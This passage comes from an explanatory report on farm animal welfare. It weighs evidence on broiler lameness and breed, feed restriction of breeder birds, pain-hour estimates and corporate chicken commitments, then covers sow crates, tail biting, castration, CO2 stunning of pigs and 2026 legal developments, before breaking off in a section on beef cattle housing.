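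Breeding companies can reply that they now select for healthy legs as well. The genetic link between heavy bodies and poor walking is only moderate, so breeders can improve weight and walking at the same time, and the soft lumps in the shinbone have become less common. But growth rates have kept rising, and *An analysis of the welfare of fast-growing and slower-growing strains*, a 2024 Royal Veterinary College review of 63 papers, concludes that selecting fast-growing birds for health has so far had only a limited effect.

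### How many broilers are lame

Researchers usually measure lameness by watching a bird walk and scoring it from 0 to 5, most often on the Bristol scale. A bird with a score of 0 walks smoothly. At 3, it has an obvious defect such as a limp or a splayed leg, often prefers to squat, and will not run. At 5, it can move only by using its wings or crawling.

Dixon cites surveys, mostly from 2011 or earlier, in which 28 per cent of broilers in Britain, 30 per cent in Denmark and 57 per cent across four European countries scored 3 or worse. *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens*, an abstract in The Veterinarian, reports a 2017 survey of 7,500 birds from 50 flocks, in which 19 per cent scored 3 or worse and fewer than 3 per cent had a perfect score. Those birds were only 29 days old on average, and lameness gets worse with age, so the lower figure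 does not show that broilers have become healthier.

Danish researchers scored how well birds walked shortly before slaughter in the winter of 2016 to 2017. Among conventional broilers, 36 per cent scored 2 or worse, compared with 10 per cent of slow-growing organic ones. These figures cannot be compared with the others, since a bird with a score of 2 can still run. Both groups walked worse in a second Danish survey in 2022, and the share of organic birds with a perfect score had fallen to about an eighth of its earlier level. Between the surveys, farmers had switched to a different breed, and the growth limit for organic birds had risen from 35 to 38 grams a day.

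All these surveys come from Europe. The United States, China and Brazil raise far more broilers than Denmark, but there is little comparable evidence from them.

A stiff or badly shaped leg might make a bird limp without hurting, so researchers have tested whether lame broilers are in pain by offering them feed with and without a painkiller. Birds with gait scores of 3 or more preferred the feed containing the drug. In other experiments, lame birds became more active after receiving painkillers. Pain accounts for both results, while the other explanations each account for only one. Birds might like the taste of the drugged feed, and some of these drugs also reduce swelling, which might help a bird walk whether or not it was in pain.

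### Breed and crowding

Fast-growing birds usually live in the most crowded sheds, so it is hard to tell how much harm comes from the breed and how much from the crowding. Rayner and colleagues compared four combinations of breed and crowding on a commercial farm, using four flocks for each, with about 12,000 to 13,500 birds per flock. Breeds A and B were slower-growing, and breed C was a widely used fast-growing one.

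| | Breed A, planned 30 kg/m² | Breed B, planned 30 kg/m² | Breed B, planned 34 kg/m² | Breed C, planned 34 kg/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per day | 44 g | 47 g | 47 g | 58 g |
| Age at slaughter | 49 days | 45 days | 45 days | 35 days |
| Actual final density | 28.1 kg/m² | 27.5 kg/m² | 31.4 kg/m² | 29.5 kg/m² |
| Died or culled on the farm | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Gait score of 3 or worse | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 16% |
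| Hock burn | 12% | 13% | 18% | 27% |
| Straw bales with birds on them, near slaughter | 93% | 91% | 84% | 0% |

The fast-growing birds did worst on every health measure in the table. Of these birds, 6.2 per cent died within 35 days, compared with 2.1 per cent of breed A over 49 days. The breed A figure excludes one flock with unusually many early deaths, but including it raises the death rate only to 4 per cent.

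Crowding does not explain these results. Breed C fell short of its target weight, so its sheds were less crowded than breed B's sheds at the higher planned density. Even so, breed C birds were almost five times as likely as those breed B birds to be clearly lame.

The researchers also looked for signs that the birds were enjoying themselves. They walked through the sheds to clear patches of floor, then counted how many birds ran, flapped or sparred there. The odds of seeing play were three to four times as high in the slower-growing breeds. Near slaughter age, no fast-growing birds were on the straw bales, most likely because they could not easily climb up or had little inclination to.

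Most of the wider research has similar findings. The Royal Veterinary College review compared fast-growing birds with slower-growing ones kept in similar conditions. The fast-growing birds died at 1.7 to 2.2 times the rate, and sores from litter affected 15 to 25 per cent more of them. They still did worse when researchers compared birds of equal weight, which is a fairer test because the slower-growing birds are older by then. Baxter and colleagues followed 34 flocks and found that birds of a slower-growing breed walked better, played more and died less often. But the two breeds differed little in ordinary activities such as foraging.

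None of this shows that crowding is harmless. Rayner and colleagues compared final densities only about 4 kilograms per square metre apart, all well below the legal maximum. EFSA's experts considered a much wider range. They estimated the density at which foot sores start to increase and birds start to walk less, and separately modelled how much floor a broiler needs for its normal behaviour. Both methods gave a maximum of 11 kilograms per square metre, or five birds of 2.2 kilograms, which is about a quarter of what EU law allows.

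The experts were only 66 to 100 per cent certain that harm begins above that density, and their task did not include weighing that harm against the price of chicken. They also recommended a maximum growth rate of 50 grams a day, dry litter at all times and a covered outdoor area from two weeks of age. They linked the birds' genes to more welfare problems than any other hazard they considered.

### Why the parents go hungry

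Broiler breeders, the parents of broilers, have much the same genes for appetite and growth as their chicks, but they have to live for more than 60 weeks. If they ate as much as they wanted, many would become too heavy to breed well, and more would go lame or die of heart disease. Farmers therefore ration their feed, most strictly in the 20 weeks or so before they mature. Dixon reports that the ration can be as little as a third of what the birds would choose to eat.

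The rationed birds are physically healthier, but they are constantly hungry, behave abnormally and show signs of frustration. Researchers call this the broiler breeder paradox. A keeper who checked only the birds' physical health would miss the problem, as with Harlow's monkeys.

Many slower-growing broilers have slower-growing or dwarf mothers, which can eat much more than fast-growing hens without becoming too heavy. But some companies cross a slower-growing parent with a fast-growing one, and the fast-growing parent still needs its feed rationed. EFSA recommends ending feed restriction, as well as the beak trimming and toe removal that many breeder chicks undergo to limit later injuries from pecking and mating. The EU's minimum standards for broilers do not apply to farms that keep only breeding birds.

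### Estimating hours of pain

Comparing a month of sore feet with a few minutes of heart failure requires a common measure. The Welfare Footprint Institute uses hours of pain at each of four intensities. It defines pain as any unpleasant feeling, including fear and frustration.

- Annoying pain does not interrupt an animal's activities or its pleasures.
- Hurtful pain interferes with both but does not prevent them.
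- Disabling pain prevents most activity and enjoyment, and only strong painkillers relieve it.
- Excruciating pain is so bad that many people would rather die than endure it.

Researchers at the Welfare Footprint Institute divide each problem, such as lameness, into stages. From published studies and their own judgement, they estimate how long each stage lasts and what share of that time a bird spends at each intensity of pain. They then multiply the time at each intensity by the share of birds affected. For example, if a condition causes 10 hours of disabling pain and affects 70 per cent of birds, it adds seven hours to the average bird's total. Most of the inputs are ranges, so the results are ranges too.

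The institute compared a conventional broiler that reaches 2.5 kilograms in 42 days with a slower-growing one that takes 56 days and lives in better conditions. It estimated that the slower-growing bird avoids at least 33 hours of disabling pain (range 13 to 53), even though it lives two weeks longer. Fast growth makes the painful conditions more common and brings them on earlier.

The 33 hours are a reduction of about 66 per cent, which implies that a conventional bird spends about 50 hours in disabling pain, or about 5 per cent of its 42-day life. The institute counts only waking hours, and if a broiler is awake for 18 hours a day, disabling pain fills nearly 7 per cent of that time. The same calculation gives about 330 hours of hurtful pain, or a third of the bird's life. These figures are flock averages, and many birds suffer much less while badly lame ones suffer much more. The estimates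 leave out infections, litter burns and pleasure, so they are not enough to judge whether a broiler's life is worth living.

The result for hurtful pain is much less certain. The best estimate is that slower growth prevents 79 hours of it, but the range runs from 260 hours prevented to 99 hours added. Someone who thinks long periods of moderate pain matter more than shorter periods of severe pain could therefore doubt that slower growth helps.

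The totals for the broilers' parents are far larger. The institute estimates that hunger causes each fast-growing breeder hen at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain, about a fifth of a 60-week life, and that a slower-growing breed would avoid about 1,800 of those hours. A hen has roughly 120 chicks a year, so the reduction comes to about 15 hours per broiler, which adds nearly half to the 33 hours the broiler itself would avoid. But this estimate is weakly supported, because researchers have done little to measure how unpleasant birds find long-term hunger.

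Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* describes a small test of how much the figures depend on who makes the estimates. Three poultry welfare scientists independently redid four of the institute's estimates for hens and broilers, using the same literature. Their ranges often overlapped by less than half, which suggests that each scientist was too confident. The institute's own figures were mostly lower than theirs, so it does not seem to exaggerate pain in general. However, one of its low figures was for heat stress in slower-growing broilers, and underestimating that would make slower breeds look better than they are.

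The figure of 33 hours is a rough estimate. The direction of the effect is much better established, because trials that count lame and dead birds also show it, and those counts don't depend on judging how painful lameness is.

### What slower growth costs

According to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, 30 non-profit organisations set up the European Chicken Commitment, also known as the Better Chicken Commitment, in 2016. Companies that sign it promise to use approved slower-growing breeds and to keep the birds at no more than 30 kilograms per square metre, with natural light, perches and something to peck at. They also promise gas stunning and outside audits. The density limit is still nearly three times EFSA's recommended maximum.

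An obvious objection to slower-growing birds is that they live longer and take up more room. A farmer who moved from 42 days at 38 kilograms per square metre to 56 days at 30 would need almost 70 per cent more floor space to produce the same weight of chicken. The birds also use more energy to stay alive. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a broiler bred to reach 2.2 kilograms at 56 days would need 27 per cent more feed energy than a current fast-growing one.

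Wageningen University and Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* examined a switch to this system in six European countries. It found that farm costs would rise by about 19 per cent, land use by 14 per cent and the carbon footprint by 6 per cent at the farm, or 11 per cent after processing. These figures appear in Herbivore Club (2026), *"Better Chicken" Is Not Justice For Chickens*, an activist newsletter that opposes the commitment, arguing that it makes chicken farming more acceptable. A study commissioned by European poultry processors estimated a much larger increase in production costs, 37.5 per cent, according to Agriland's *Better Chicken Commitment may increase broiler production costs by 37.5%*.

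The added emissions are a drawback of slower growth, but even slower-growing chicken is a low-emission meat. Faunalytics' *Chicken Welfare Versus Emissions* summarises a Swedish study in which chicken from the highest-emission system caused less than half the emissions of pork and about a seventeenth of those of beef.

Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare*, a commentary in *Nature Food*, that slower-growing breeds spare each bird 15 to 100 hours of intense pain for about one dollar more per kilogram of meat, as Sentient Media reported. A 2.5-kilogram broiler yields about 1.8 kilograms of meat, so at 33 hours per bird, buyers would pay about 5 cents for each hour of pain avoided, or between 3 and 14 cents across the institute's range. Anyone who gives a chicken's pain much weight at all will probably think that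 cheap, though the price rise would still matter to people who buy chicken because they cannot afford other meat.

Switching to slower-growing chickens could increase total suffering by increasing the number of birds, but disabling pain falls in one economic model. Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* summarises the model, which assumes that farmers choose the most profitable slaughter weight and people keep eating the same amount of chicken. In its scenario for American chicken sold in cuts, the number of birds rises by 48 per cent and the total time birds spend on farms by 69 per cent, while disabling pain falls by 75 per cent. If that fall is for each bird rather than for the whole industry, total disabling pain would still drop to 37 per cent of its original level, because 1.48 times as many birds would each have a quarter of the pain.

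Disabling pain therefore falls sharply in this model, although total time in mild discomfort rises. Higher prices would probably also lead people to buy less chicken, which would reduce the number of birds. But if broilers' lives are bad even in the better sheds, 69 per cent more time there is a serious drawback, and people who want fewer farm animals have reason to dislike the reform.

The Royal Veterinary College review also raises the option of keeping fast-growing birds but slaughtering them before their health declines. This would shorten the worst period of each bird's life, but it would take more birds to produce the same amount of meat, and the birds' parents would still go hungry.

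### How far companies have kept their promises

More than 410 companies across Europe signed the commitment, which gave them until 2026 to comply. A year before the deadline, most were far from doing so. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming tracked 107 of the most influential companies, and Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025* reports the results. Only 76 of the 107 disclosed any progress. Of those, 36 had moved less than 10 per cent of their supply to slower-growing breeds, including 17 that had moved none. Nine had moved more than half. Three companies complied in full: the Norwegian producer Norsk Kylling, the Norwegian grocer REMA 1000 and the British supermarket Waitrose, which went from 14 to 100 per cent slower-growing birds in a year.

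Companies have made much more progress on reducing crowding than on changing the breed. British companies' average compliance with the density limit rose from 38 per cent in 2024 to 68 per cent in 2025, and eight of the twelve main supermarkets now apply the limit to all their fresh chicken. A farmer can lower the density by putting fewer chicks in an existing shed, but changing the breed requires new parent flocks and a longer production cycle. Evidence from Rayner and colleagues suggests that lowering the density helps the birds less than changing the breed.

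Eighteen British brands, including KFC, Burger King and Nando's, have withdrawn from a commitment that included switching to slower-growing breeds. KFC said that suppliers could not provide enough of these chickens and that it would lower densities but keep conventional breeds, according to Poultry News. According to the campaign group THL UK, KFC and seven other hospitality companies have formed a Sustainable Chicken Forum, which cites carbon emissions and supply as reasons for caution. The companies are partly responsible for the supply problem, because breeding companies and farmers have little reason to invest in slower-growing flocks until large buyers order them. New Food's *McDonald's and KFC criticised by NGO coalition over stalled chicken welfare reforms* reports that a coalition of animal welfare groups has concluded that voluntary promises have reached their limits and that only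 EU legislation will bring faster change.

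## Pigs: crates, crowded pens and tail biting

Most of a pig's suffering comes from its housing, whereas breeding causes much of a broiler's. Farmers can change housing without waiting for a new breed. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare of pigs on farm*, a scientific opinion for EFSA, identified 16 serious welfare problems among Europe's pigs. They ranked only one, the inability to explore or forage, as highly relevant for every kind of pig they assessed, from piglets to breeding boars.

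A fattening pig spends most of its six-month life in a crowded group, while a breeding sow lives about three years and may spend most of that time alone in a crate. If a sow rears 25 piglets a year and each lives six months, about a dozen of her offspring are alive at any time, so sows are a small minority of pigs.

### The sow's cycle

An average sow goes through her five-month breeding cycle five or six times, according to *Productivity of mother pigs is lower, and mortality greater* (Schuck-Paim and Alonso, 2022). Each cycle ends with birth, called farrowing, and a few weeks of nursing. About five days after the farmer removes the piglets, the sow comes into heat and a worker inseminates her again.

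On a farm that uses crates throughout, the sow spends her pregnancy in a gestation crate about 0.6 metres wide and 2 metres long, roughly the length of a single bed and two-thirds of its width. She can stand up and lie down, but she cannot walk or turn round. A few days before the birth, workers move her to a farrowing crate, which is about as narrow but has room on either side for the piglets. After weaning, she goes back to a gestation crate.

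A sow first becomes pregnant at about eight months old. If she stays in crates from then until slaughter at three years, she spends more than three-quarters of her life in them.

European Union law shortens this confinement but does not end it. Farmers may keep a sow in a stall for the first four weeks after insemination, and in a farrowing crate from a week before the birth until weaning, normally 28 days after it. A farmer who used all of that time, and also crated her for the five days between weaning and insemination, would confine her for 68 days of a 148-day cycle, or 46 per cent.

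### What crates do to a sow

A sow that cannot walk loses muscle and bone strength, and lying on a hard floor gives her pressure sores. Jang and Oh (2022) found both effects in stalls when they reviewed the research in *Management factors affecting gestating sows' welfare in group housing systems*. Schuck-Paim and Alonso also list ulcers, grazes, poorer heart function and weaker immunity.

Crated sows also repeatedly bite the bars, rub their noses against the crate and chew with nothing in their mouths. Researchers call such behaviour stereotypic, meaning repetitive and without apparent purpose. Hunger probably contributes. Farmers ration feed for pregnant sows, as they do for broiler breeders, to stop them getting too fat, and a sow can finish a concentrated ration in minutes. A wild pig would spend hours looking for the same amount of food, but a crated sow has nowhere to forage.

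Bedding and a clean floor can make a crate more comfortable, but Nielsen and colleagues concluded that a sow can move about and explore only if the farmer takes her out of it.

Several studies, however, found no difference in cortisol, the stress hormone, between sows in stalls and sows in groups. Someone who judges welfare by biological functioning, as the Australian reviewers did in 2001, could take this as a sign that crates do little harm. But cortisol is a better measure of sudden fright than of months of frustration, and it does not measure weak bones or sore shoulders.

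### Fighting and feeding

Crates solve some problems. Unfamiliar sows housed together fight until they settle which ranks higher. Low-ranking sows suffer the most bites, scratches and lameness, and stronger sows may steal their food. In a crate, a sow cannot attack her neighbour or take her ration. Workers can also feed each sow according to her needs and quickly notice one that falls ill. Crates are cheap to build and save labour.

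Sows in group housing fight mostly in the first days after mixing, and in several experiments they fought less when they had more room. In one that Jang and Oh cite, sows with 2.25 square metres each had more fresh scratches and deep wounds than sows with 3 square metres. In another experiment, space affected aggression and stress but not skin injuries.

The EU's four-week exception lets farmers avoid mixing sows in early pregnancy, when a fight might make a sow lose her litter. But Nielsen and colleagues found that farmers can limit the harm from mixing at any stage by using special mixing pens, laying out the home pen well and feeding the sows properly. If they are right, the exception is mostly a convenience for farmers.

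Electronic feeders solve much of the feeding problem. Each sow wears an ear tag, and when she walks into a feeding cubicle, a gate shuts behind her and the machine releases her own ration. *Varied residential options for gestating sows ensured welfare and productivity* (Wallgren, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a Swedish farm that uses this system for 150 to 160 pregnant sows at a time. The sows could move between a tent with deep straw and a barn with sawdust and chopped straw, and had about 3.4 square metres each.

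The researchers filmed the sows for 24 hours in each season and recorded no stereotypic behaviour. The sows fought little for most of the year, though they queued and jostled more at the feeders in winter. Staff spent about half an hour a day looking after the whole group. Sows weaned 13 piglets per litter, almost exactly the Swedish average. In a year, 9 per cent of sows needed antibiotics for lameness, compared with 23 per cent in other Swedish herds.

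The study covered a single farm, and people from the farm and the feeder's manufacturer helped write it. The other Swedish herds also keep pregnant sows loose, so the study does not compare group housing with crates. It does show that a commercial farm can avoid crates without the fights, thin sows or heavy workload that defenders of crates predict.

### Whether crates save lives

The National Pork Producers Council, which represents the American pork industry, went further, telling the Supreme Court that crate-free housing "increases sow mortality, reduces litter sizes, and reduces productivity". Schuck-Paim and Alonso, who also wrote the *Nature Food* commentary on slower-growing broilers, tested this with industry figures from 17 countries for 2015 to 2019. They looked at the share of sows that died on the farm each year and the number of pigs sold per sow.

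Crates for pregnant sows are the norm in the United States, Canada and Brazil. Twelve EU countries limit them to the first four weeks of pregnancy, and Sweden and the United Kingdom ban them completely.

In the countries where crates are the norm, sows died at a significantly higher rate and farmers sold significantly fewer pigs per sow than in the twelve that limit crates. The European farmers sold more even though they weaned piglets at 28 days or later, which leaves time for fewer litters a year than the 21 days usual in the Americas.

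This does not prove that crates kill sows or make them less productive. The three countries where crates are the norm are all in the Americas and the others are all in Europe, so the groups also differ in breeds, feed, climate, farm size and management. If European breeding added two pigs per sow each year and moving sows out of crates reduced output by one, Europe would still produce more pigs per sow, even though crates raised output. Schuck-Paim and Alonso make the same general point and do not claim to have found a cause.

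The statistics are also weaker than they look. The model treats each country's result in each year as a separate observation, for a total of almost 90. But a country with a high sow death rate in 2016 will probably have a high rate in 2017 too, so the real sample is closer to 17 countries, only three of them in the crate group. The data also leave out culling, so a farmer who promptly sends failing sows to slaughter will record fewer deaths on the farm than one who waits, even if both herds are equally unhealthy.

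The comparison shows that limiting crates does not inevitably lead to high mortality and low output, since twelve countries limited them and still did better on both. It is weaker evidence about a complete ban, because the twelve still allow stalls in early pregnancy, and the British figures up to 2018 mix indoor and outdoor herds.

Experiments that compare stalls and groups directly are better evidence about cause. According to Jang and Oh, sows in groups with electronic feeders were at least as productive as sows in stalls. The case that sows need crates to stay alive and productive is therefore weak. The remaining advantages of crates are mainly lower costs and fewer fights on farms that manage groups badly.

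None of this establishes how the sows feel, since a productive sow can still have poor welfare. Schuck-Paim and Alonso note that sows bred for very large litters have more complications around birth.

### Farrowing crates and crushed piglets

The argument for farrowing crates is better because it concerns the piglets' lives. A sow can weigh more than 200 kilograms, while a newborn piglet weighs about 1.4. Piglets stay close to her for warmth and milk, and she can crush one when she lies down. The bars make her lie down more slowly and give the piglets space to escape.

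Farrowing crates also stop a sow building a nest. In the day or so before giving birth, a sow that can move freely looks for a sheltered place, digs a hollow and lines it with grass and branches. Sows still try to do this after generations of indoor breeding, and a sow in a crate often paws and roots at the bare floor. Nielsen and colleagues rated seven welfare problems as highly relevant in farrowing crates, including heat stress, skin injuries and the inability to behave maternally. They rated none that highly for sows in farrowing pens or outdoors.

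The experts then estimated how much space a sow needs for her piglets to survive. In a pen without a crate, piglet deaths rise as the sow's space falls below 6.6 square metres. Above that size, the sow and her piglets have more freedom, but no more piglets survive. Farmers can also use a crate that opens. The experts estimated that if the sow has about 4.3 to 6.3 square metres, closing the crate for seven days after birth would save as many piglets as closing it until weaning. Their range for the number of days was wide, from 3.4 to 16.

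So most of a crate's benefit comes in the first week or so, but the sow normally stays in it for four or five weeks. The experts supported a move to pens but warned that an average farm would need at least six months to adapt. More piglets died in Stolba and Wood-Gush's pen than in well-run confinement systems, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

Breeding makes the problem harder because some sows now regularly have more piglets than working teats. A crate may stop a sow from crushing her piglets, but it doesn't address this shortage. Some of the litter will go hungry unless the farmer moves them to another sow or rears them artificially. Nielsen and colleagues advise artificial rearing only as a last resort.

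### The fattening pig's pen

Farms take piglets from their mothers at three or four weeks old. In the wild, weaning is gradual and takes months. On a farm, a piglet loses its mother and her milk on the same day, and usually has to live with unfamiliar pigs too. The harm increases steeply the earlier piglets are weaned, especially before 21 days. EFSA's experts therefore wanted the EU to keep its 28-day minimum and reconsider the exception that lets some farms wean earlier.

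The pig then lives in one or more indoor pens until slaughter. Many pens have slatted floors, with gaps that let dung and urine fall into a pit below. Slats save labour and keep the pigs fairly clean, but they are hard to lie on. Long straw, the material pigs most like to root in, can fall through the gaps and block the drains, which gives farmers a reason not to provide it.

Pigs are also short of space. Nielsen and colleagues calculated that a 110-kilogram pig needs at least 0.77 square metres of solid floor to lie down at a comfortable temperature, plus a separate area for dunging and moving about. The EU's pig directive requires only 0.65 square metres in total for a pig of that weight. A pen can therefore be legal even if its pigs cannot all lie down comfortably at once. Nielsen and colleagues recommended more space but found no clear point at which extra space stops helping.

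Pigs prefer to dung away from where they sleep, as Stolba and Wood-Gush saw on their hillside. In a crowded pen they cannot keep the two areas apart, so they may have to lie in their own waste. Ammonia from the waste irritates their lungs, and levels above 10 to 15 parts per million may endanger their health.

### Why pigs bite tails

Pigs are strongly motivated to root and chew, even when they have plenty to eat. In a bare pen, they have only concrete, metal and other pigs to root at and chew, and a tail is soft, moves and is within easy reach. A pig may at first mouth a pen-mate's tail without doing much damage. But once the skin breaks, the blood attracts more biting, and several pigs may go after the same animal. A badly bitten tail can become infected, and the infection can spread to the spine.

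Besides boredom, EFSA's experts identified crowding, unsuitable floors, stale air, illness and poor diets as risks for tail biting. A pig short of certain amino acids or minerals is more likely to bite, and so is one that has to compete for a place at the trough. Illness and biting can each lead to the other, so a farm often has both at once. Because biting has several causes, outbreaks can seem unpredictable, and a farmer who adds straw but doesn't fix broken ventilation may still have one.

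Farmers usually respond to tail biting by cutting off part of each piglet's tail in the first days of life, which is called docking. A shorter tail is harder to bite, and the stump may be more sensitive, which would make the pig move away sooner. Docking reduces tail wounds, but it hurts the piglet and leaves the pen just as bare, so the pigs that would have bitten tails are still frustrated.

Docking also makes poor living conditions harder to detect. Nielsen and colleagues recommend that slaughterhouses record tail wounds as a sign of how pigs lived on the farm. But if a farmer docks every pig, the number of wounds may fall even though the pigs have no more space or straw. Tail wounds then become an unreliable sign of welfare, as weight gain was in Harrison's day, when antibiotics kept sick calves growing.

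The experts concluded that farmers should not dock tails routinely, and that good husbandry makes docking unnecessary. Farmers who dock can fairly argue that a chewed tail hurts more than a quick cut and that stopping without changing the pen would make matters worse, which is a good reason to change the pen first. Sweden and Finland ban docking, and farmers there raise pigs with whole tails commercially. EU law also forbids routine docking, but it makes exceptions for farms that have tried other measures, and most European farms still dock.

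Loose material such as straw, hay or silage usually prevents biting better than the chains and blocks that many farmers hang in pens. Farmers have to top it up regularly because pigs lose interest once it is no longer fresh. Docking takes a few seconds per piglet, whereas straw requires money and labour every day until slaughter. Biting also costs farmers money through infections and condemned meat, but docking lets them avoid much of that cost without paying for a better pen.

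### Castration and teeth

Farmers in most countries castrate male piglets, usually within a week of birth, because meat from some mature males has an unpleasant smell called boar taint. Castration is painful even in the first week, but the EU's pig directive requires an anaesthetic and lasting pain relief only after the seventh day of life, so farmers can avoid the requirement by castrating earlier. Some countries are stricter. Germany, for example, has required anaesthesia at any age since 2021.

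Farmers can also leave males intact, as most British farmers do, and slaughter them before taint becomes common. But intact males fight and mount one another more, and some injure their penises or go lame. A vaccine prevents taint without surgery by making the pig's immune system block the hormone that drives the testicles. Nielsen and colleagues found that vaccinated pigs had fewer injuries and less lameness than intact males, though vaccination also has some welfare drawbacks.

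Some farmers also clip or grind piglets' sharp teeth so that the piglets don't cut the sow's udder or one another as they compete for teats. Clipping always injures the tooth. Grinding can avoid this if done carefully, but being held still for it stresses the piglet.

### Carbon dioxide stunning

At the slaughterhouse, workers often move pigs in small groups into a cage that is lowered into a pit of concentrated carbon dioxide. The gas forms an acid on the wet surfaces of the eyes, nose and airways, and makes the pigs feel that they are suffocating. Many gasp and try to escape before they lose consciousness. The method's advantages are that pigs stay together and workers do not have to restrain each one as they do for electrical stunning.

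Slaughterhouses use carbon dioxide to stun about nine in ten pigs in England and Wales, according to FarmingUK's *Government moves to ban CO2 pig stunning over animal welfare fears* (2026). On 26 October 2026 the UK's governments proposed to phase it out. In its *Consultation on Carbon Dioxide Stunning of Pigs*, which runs until 21 December, the British farming ministry, Defra, accepts that the gas causes "significant pain, suffering and distress" and names inert gases as an alternative. Argon and nitrogen make a pig unconscious by displacing oxygen, and they don't sting or cause the same desperate urge to breathe.

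The distress lasts well under a minute in most pigs, compared with six months in the pen. But it affects nearly every pig that goes through the system, however well its farmer kept it, and slaughterhouses could end this distress without any change to farms.

### The law on crates in late 2026

The EU's limit on sow stalls has applied to new buildings since 2003 and to all farms since 2013, though some farms still break it. In 2018 campaigners began a petition called End the Cage Age, which 1.4 million people signed. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised in June 2021 that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages for all the animals the petition covered, including sows. It missed the deadline and set no new one, so the petition's organisers took it to court.

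They won on 25 November 2026, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission must publish a new timetable as long as it still intends to act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026). Campaigners celebrated, but the court did not order a ban. In the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), the institute's legislative manager, Gabriela Kubíková, pointed out that the duty depends on the Commission's intention, so the Commission could escape it by abandoning the plan. The Commission may also be more reluctant to promise dates in future.

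The plan remains in place for now. In its livestock strategy of July 2026, the Commission promised new rules for pigs by July 2027, with pens in place of crates and equivalent standards for imports, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reported. But the Commission's work programme for 2027, published in November, does not mention the revision. Even if the Commission proposes the rules on time, the European Parliament and national governments must agree to them, and farmers will probably get years to adapt.

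No federal law in the United States restricts gestation crates, but eleven states do. California's Proposition 12, which 63 per cent of voters approved in 2018, goes further than most by banning the sale of pork from the offspring of crated sows, wherever the farm is. Each sow must be able to stand up, lie down, turn round and stretch her limbs, which is almost exactly the standard Brambell's committee set in 1965. She must also have at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres), which is nearly twice the area of a crate but slightly less than each sow had in the group with more wounds in the crowding experiment. The law also lets farmers use farrowing crates from five days before the expected birth until weaning.

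Pork producers objected that California was dictating how farmers in other states keep their pigs. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023, so the producers turned to Congress. The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from applying such rules to pork from elsewhere, and the House of Representatives included similar wording in its 2026 farm bill. The Senate Agriculture Committee voted 11 to 10 against the idea, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (2026).

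On 6 December, the two chambers' agriculture leaders released a final text that leaves the measure out (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*, *Newsweek*). Congress has until 11 December to pass the bill. Proposition 12 therefore looks safe for now, although its opponents can try again in another bill.

California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, buy only about 6 per cent of American pork, while farms without gestation crates produce more than 45 per cent, according to *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Center for Humane Economy. If these figures are roughly right, the two states' laws cannot be the main reason so many farms have given up crates, and repealing them would not necessarily bring the crates back.

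The United Kingdom banned gestation crates in 1999, but most indoor sows there still give birth in farrowing crates. The government is considering phasing these out but has not yet published a consultation. The main dispute is over temporary crating. Compassion in World Farming's *Help End the Cage Age for mother pigs* urges ministers to require pens with no crating, because temporary crating could confine a sow for up to ten days, starting before she gives birth.

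EFSA's estimate supports closing the crate for about a week after birth if the pen is small, which is close to what the temporary systems do. But it gives no reason to confine a sow before the birth, when there are no piglets to crush and she most wants to build a nest. Farmers confine sows early partly because they can't predict exactly when a sow will give birth, and some litters are born at night with nobody there to close the crate.

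## Cattle: feedlots, dairy herds and uneven evidence

Most broilers and fattening pigs live indoors until slaughter, so research on indoor housing covers most of their lives. Cattle are harder to judge as a group because some graze for years, others never leave a barn, and many beef cattle move from pasture to a feedlot.

### From pasture to feedlot or barn

Left alone, a beef cow weans her calf gradually, when it is 7 to 14 months old. European farmers usually separate the two more or less abruptly at 5 to 11 months, according to the EFSA opinion *Welfare of beef cattle* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, July 2025). Separated calves call and pace, and they eat and lie down less. The experts advise against weaning before six months and prefer to do it in two stages. In one method, the calf wears a nose flap that stops it sucking while it stays with its mother, so it loses her milk before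 it loses her company.

The calf then goes to be fattened. About 14.4 million cattle are in feedlots in the United States, mostly outdoors (Hayes, Matthews and colleagues, 2025, *Feasibility of Adding Supplemental Solid Rubber Mats to a Confined Slatted Barn*). In the EU, most beef cattle spend the whole fattening period in barns with no outdoor access, often on concrete slats.

Slats save farmers the cost of straw, but they are hard and slippery. When part of a hoof rests over a gap, the rest of the sole bears more pressure. EFSA's experts were more than 90 per cent certain that cattle on slats are more likely to go lame, slip and rest badly than cattle on bedding. Rubber mats help, but are less comfortable than straw. Severe lameness is uncommon in both systems. In a 2019 study of eight Italian farms, 1.86 per cent of bulls on slats became so lame that they needed early culling, compared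 with 0.56 per cent on deep litter.

Hayes and colleagues laid extra rubber mats in an Illinois barn with a slatted floor for 56 calves weaned at an average age of 86 days. The calves used the mats at once, but the farm culled 43 per cent of the heifers and 19 per cent of the steers early. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the mats helped, or how much early weaning or the slats contributed to the losses.

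Cattle on slats typically have 1.8 to 3.2 square metres each, and cattle on bedding 2.4 to 5.5. Nielsen and colleagues estimated that cattle need about 13 square metres. They judged that cattle over 400 kilograms like to lie about 5 metres apart, which takes roughly 11 square metres per animal in a group of eight, and then added room to stand and feed. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 50 square metres, and it reflects what cattle prefer rather than the point at which crowding starts to harm them. But even 5 square metres is more than cattle on slats usually get.

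Outdoor access is also poorly studied in beef cattle, so the experts had to rely mostly on research on dairy cows. One experiment let steers choose between pasture and a feedlot pen with a compost surface. The steers spent 75 per cent of their time on the pasture and did 81 per cent of their lying there.

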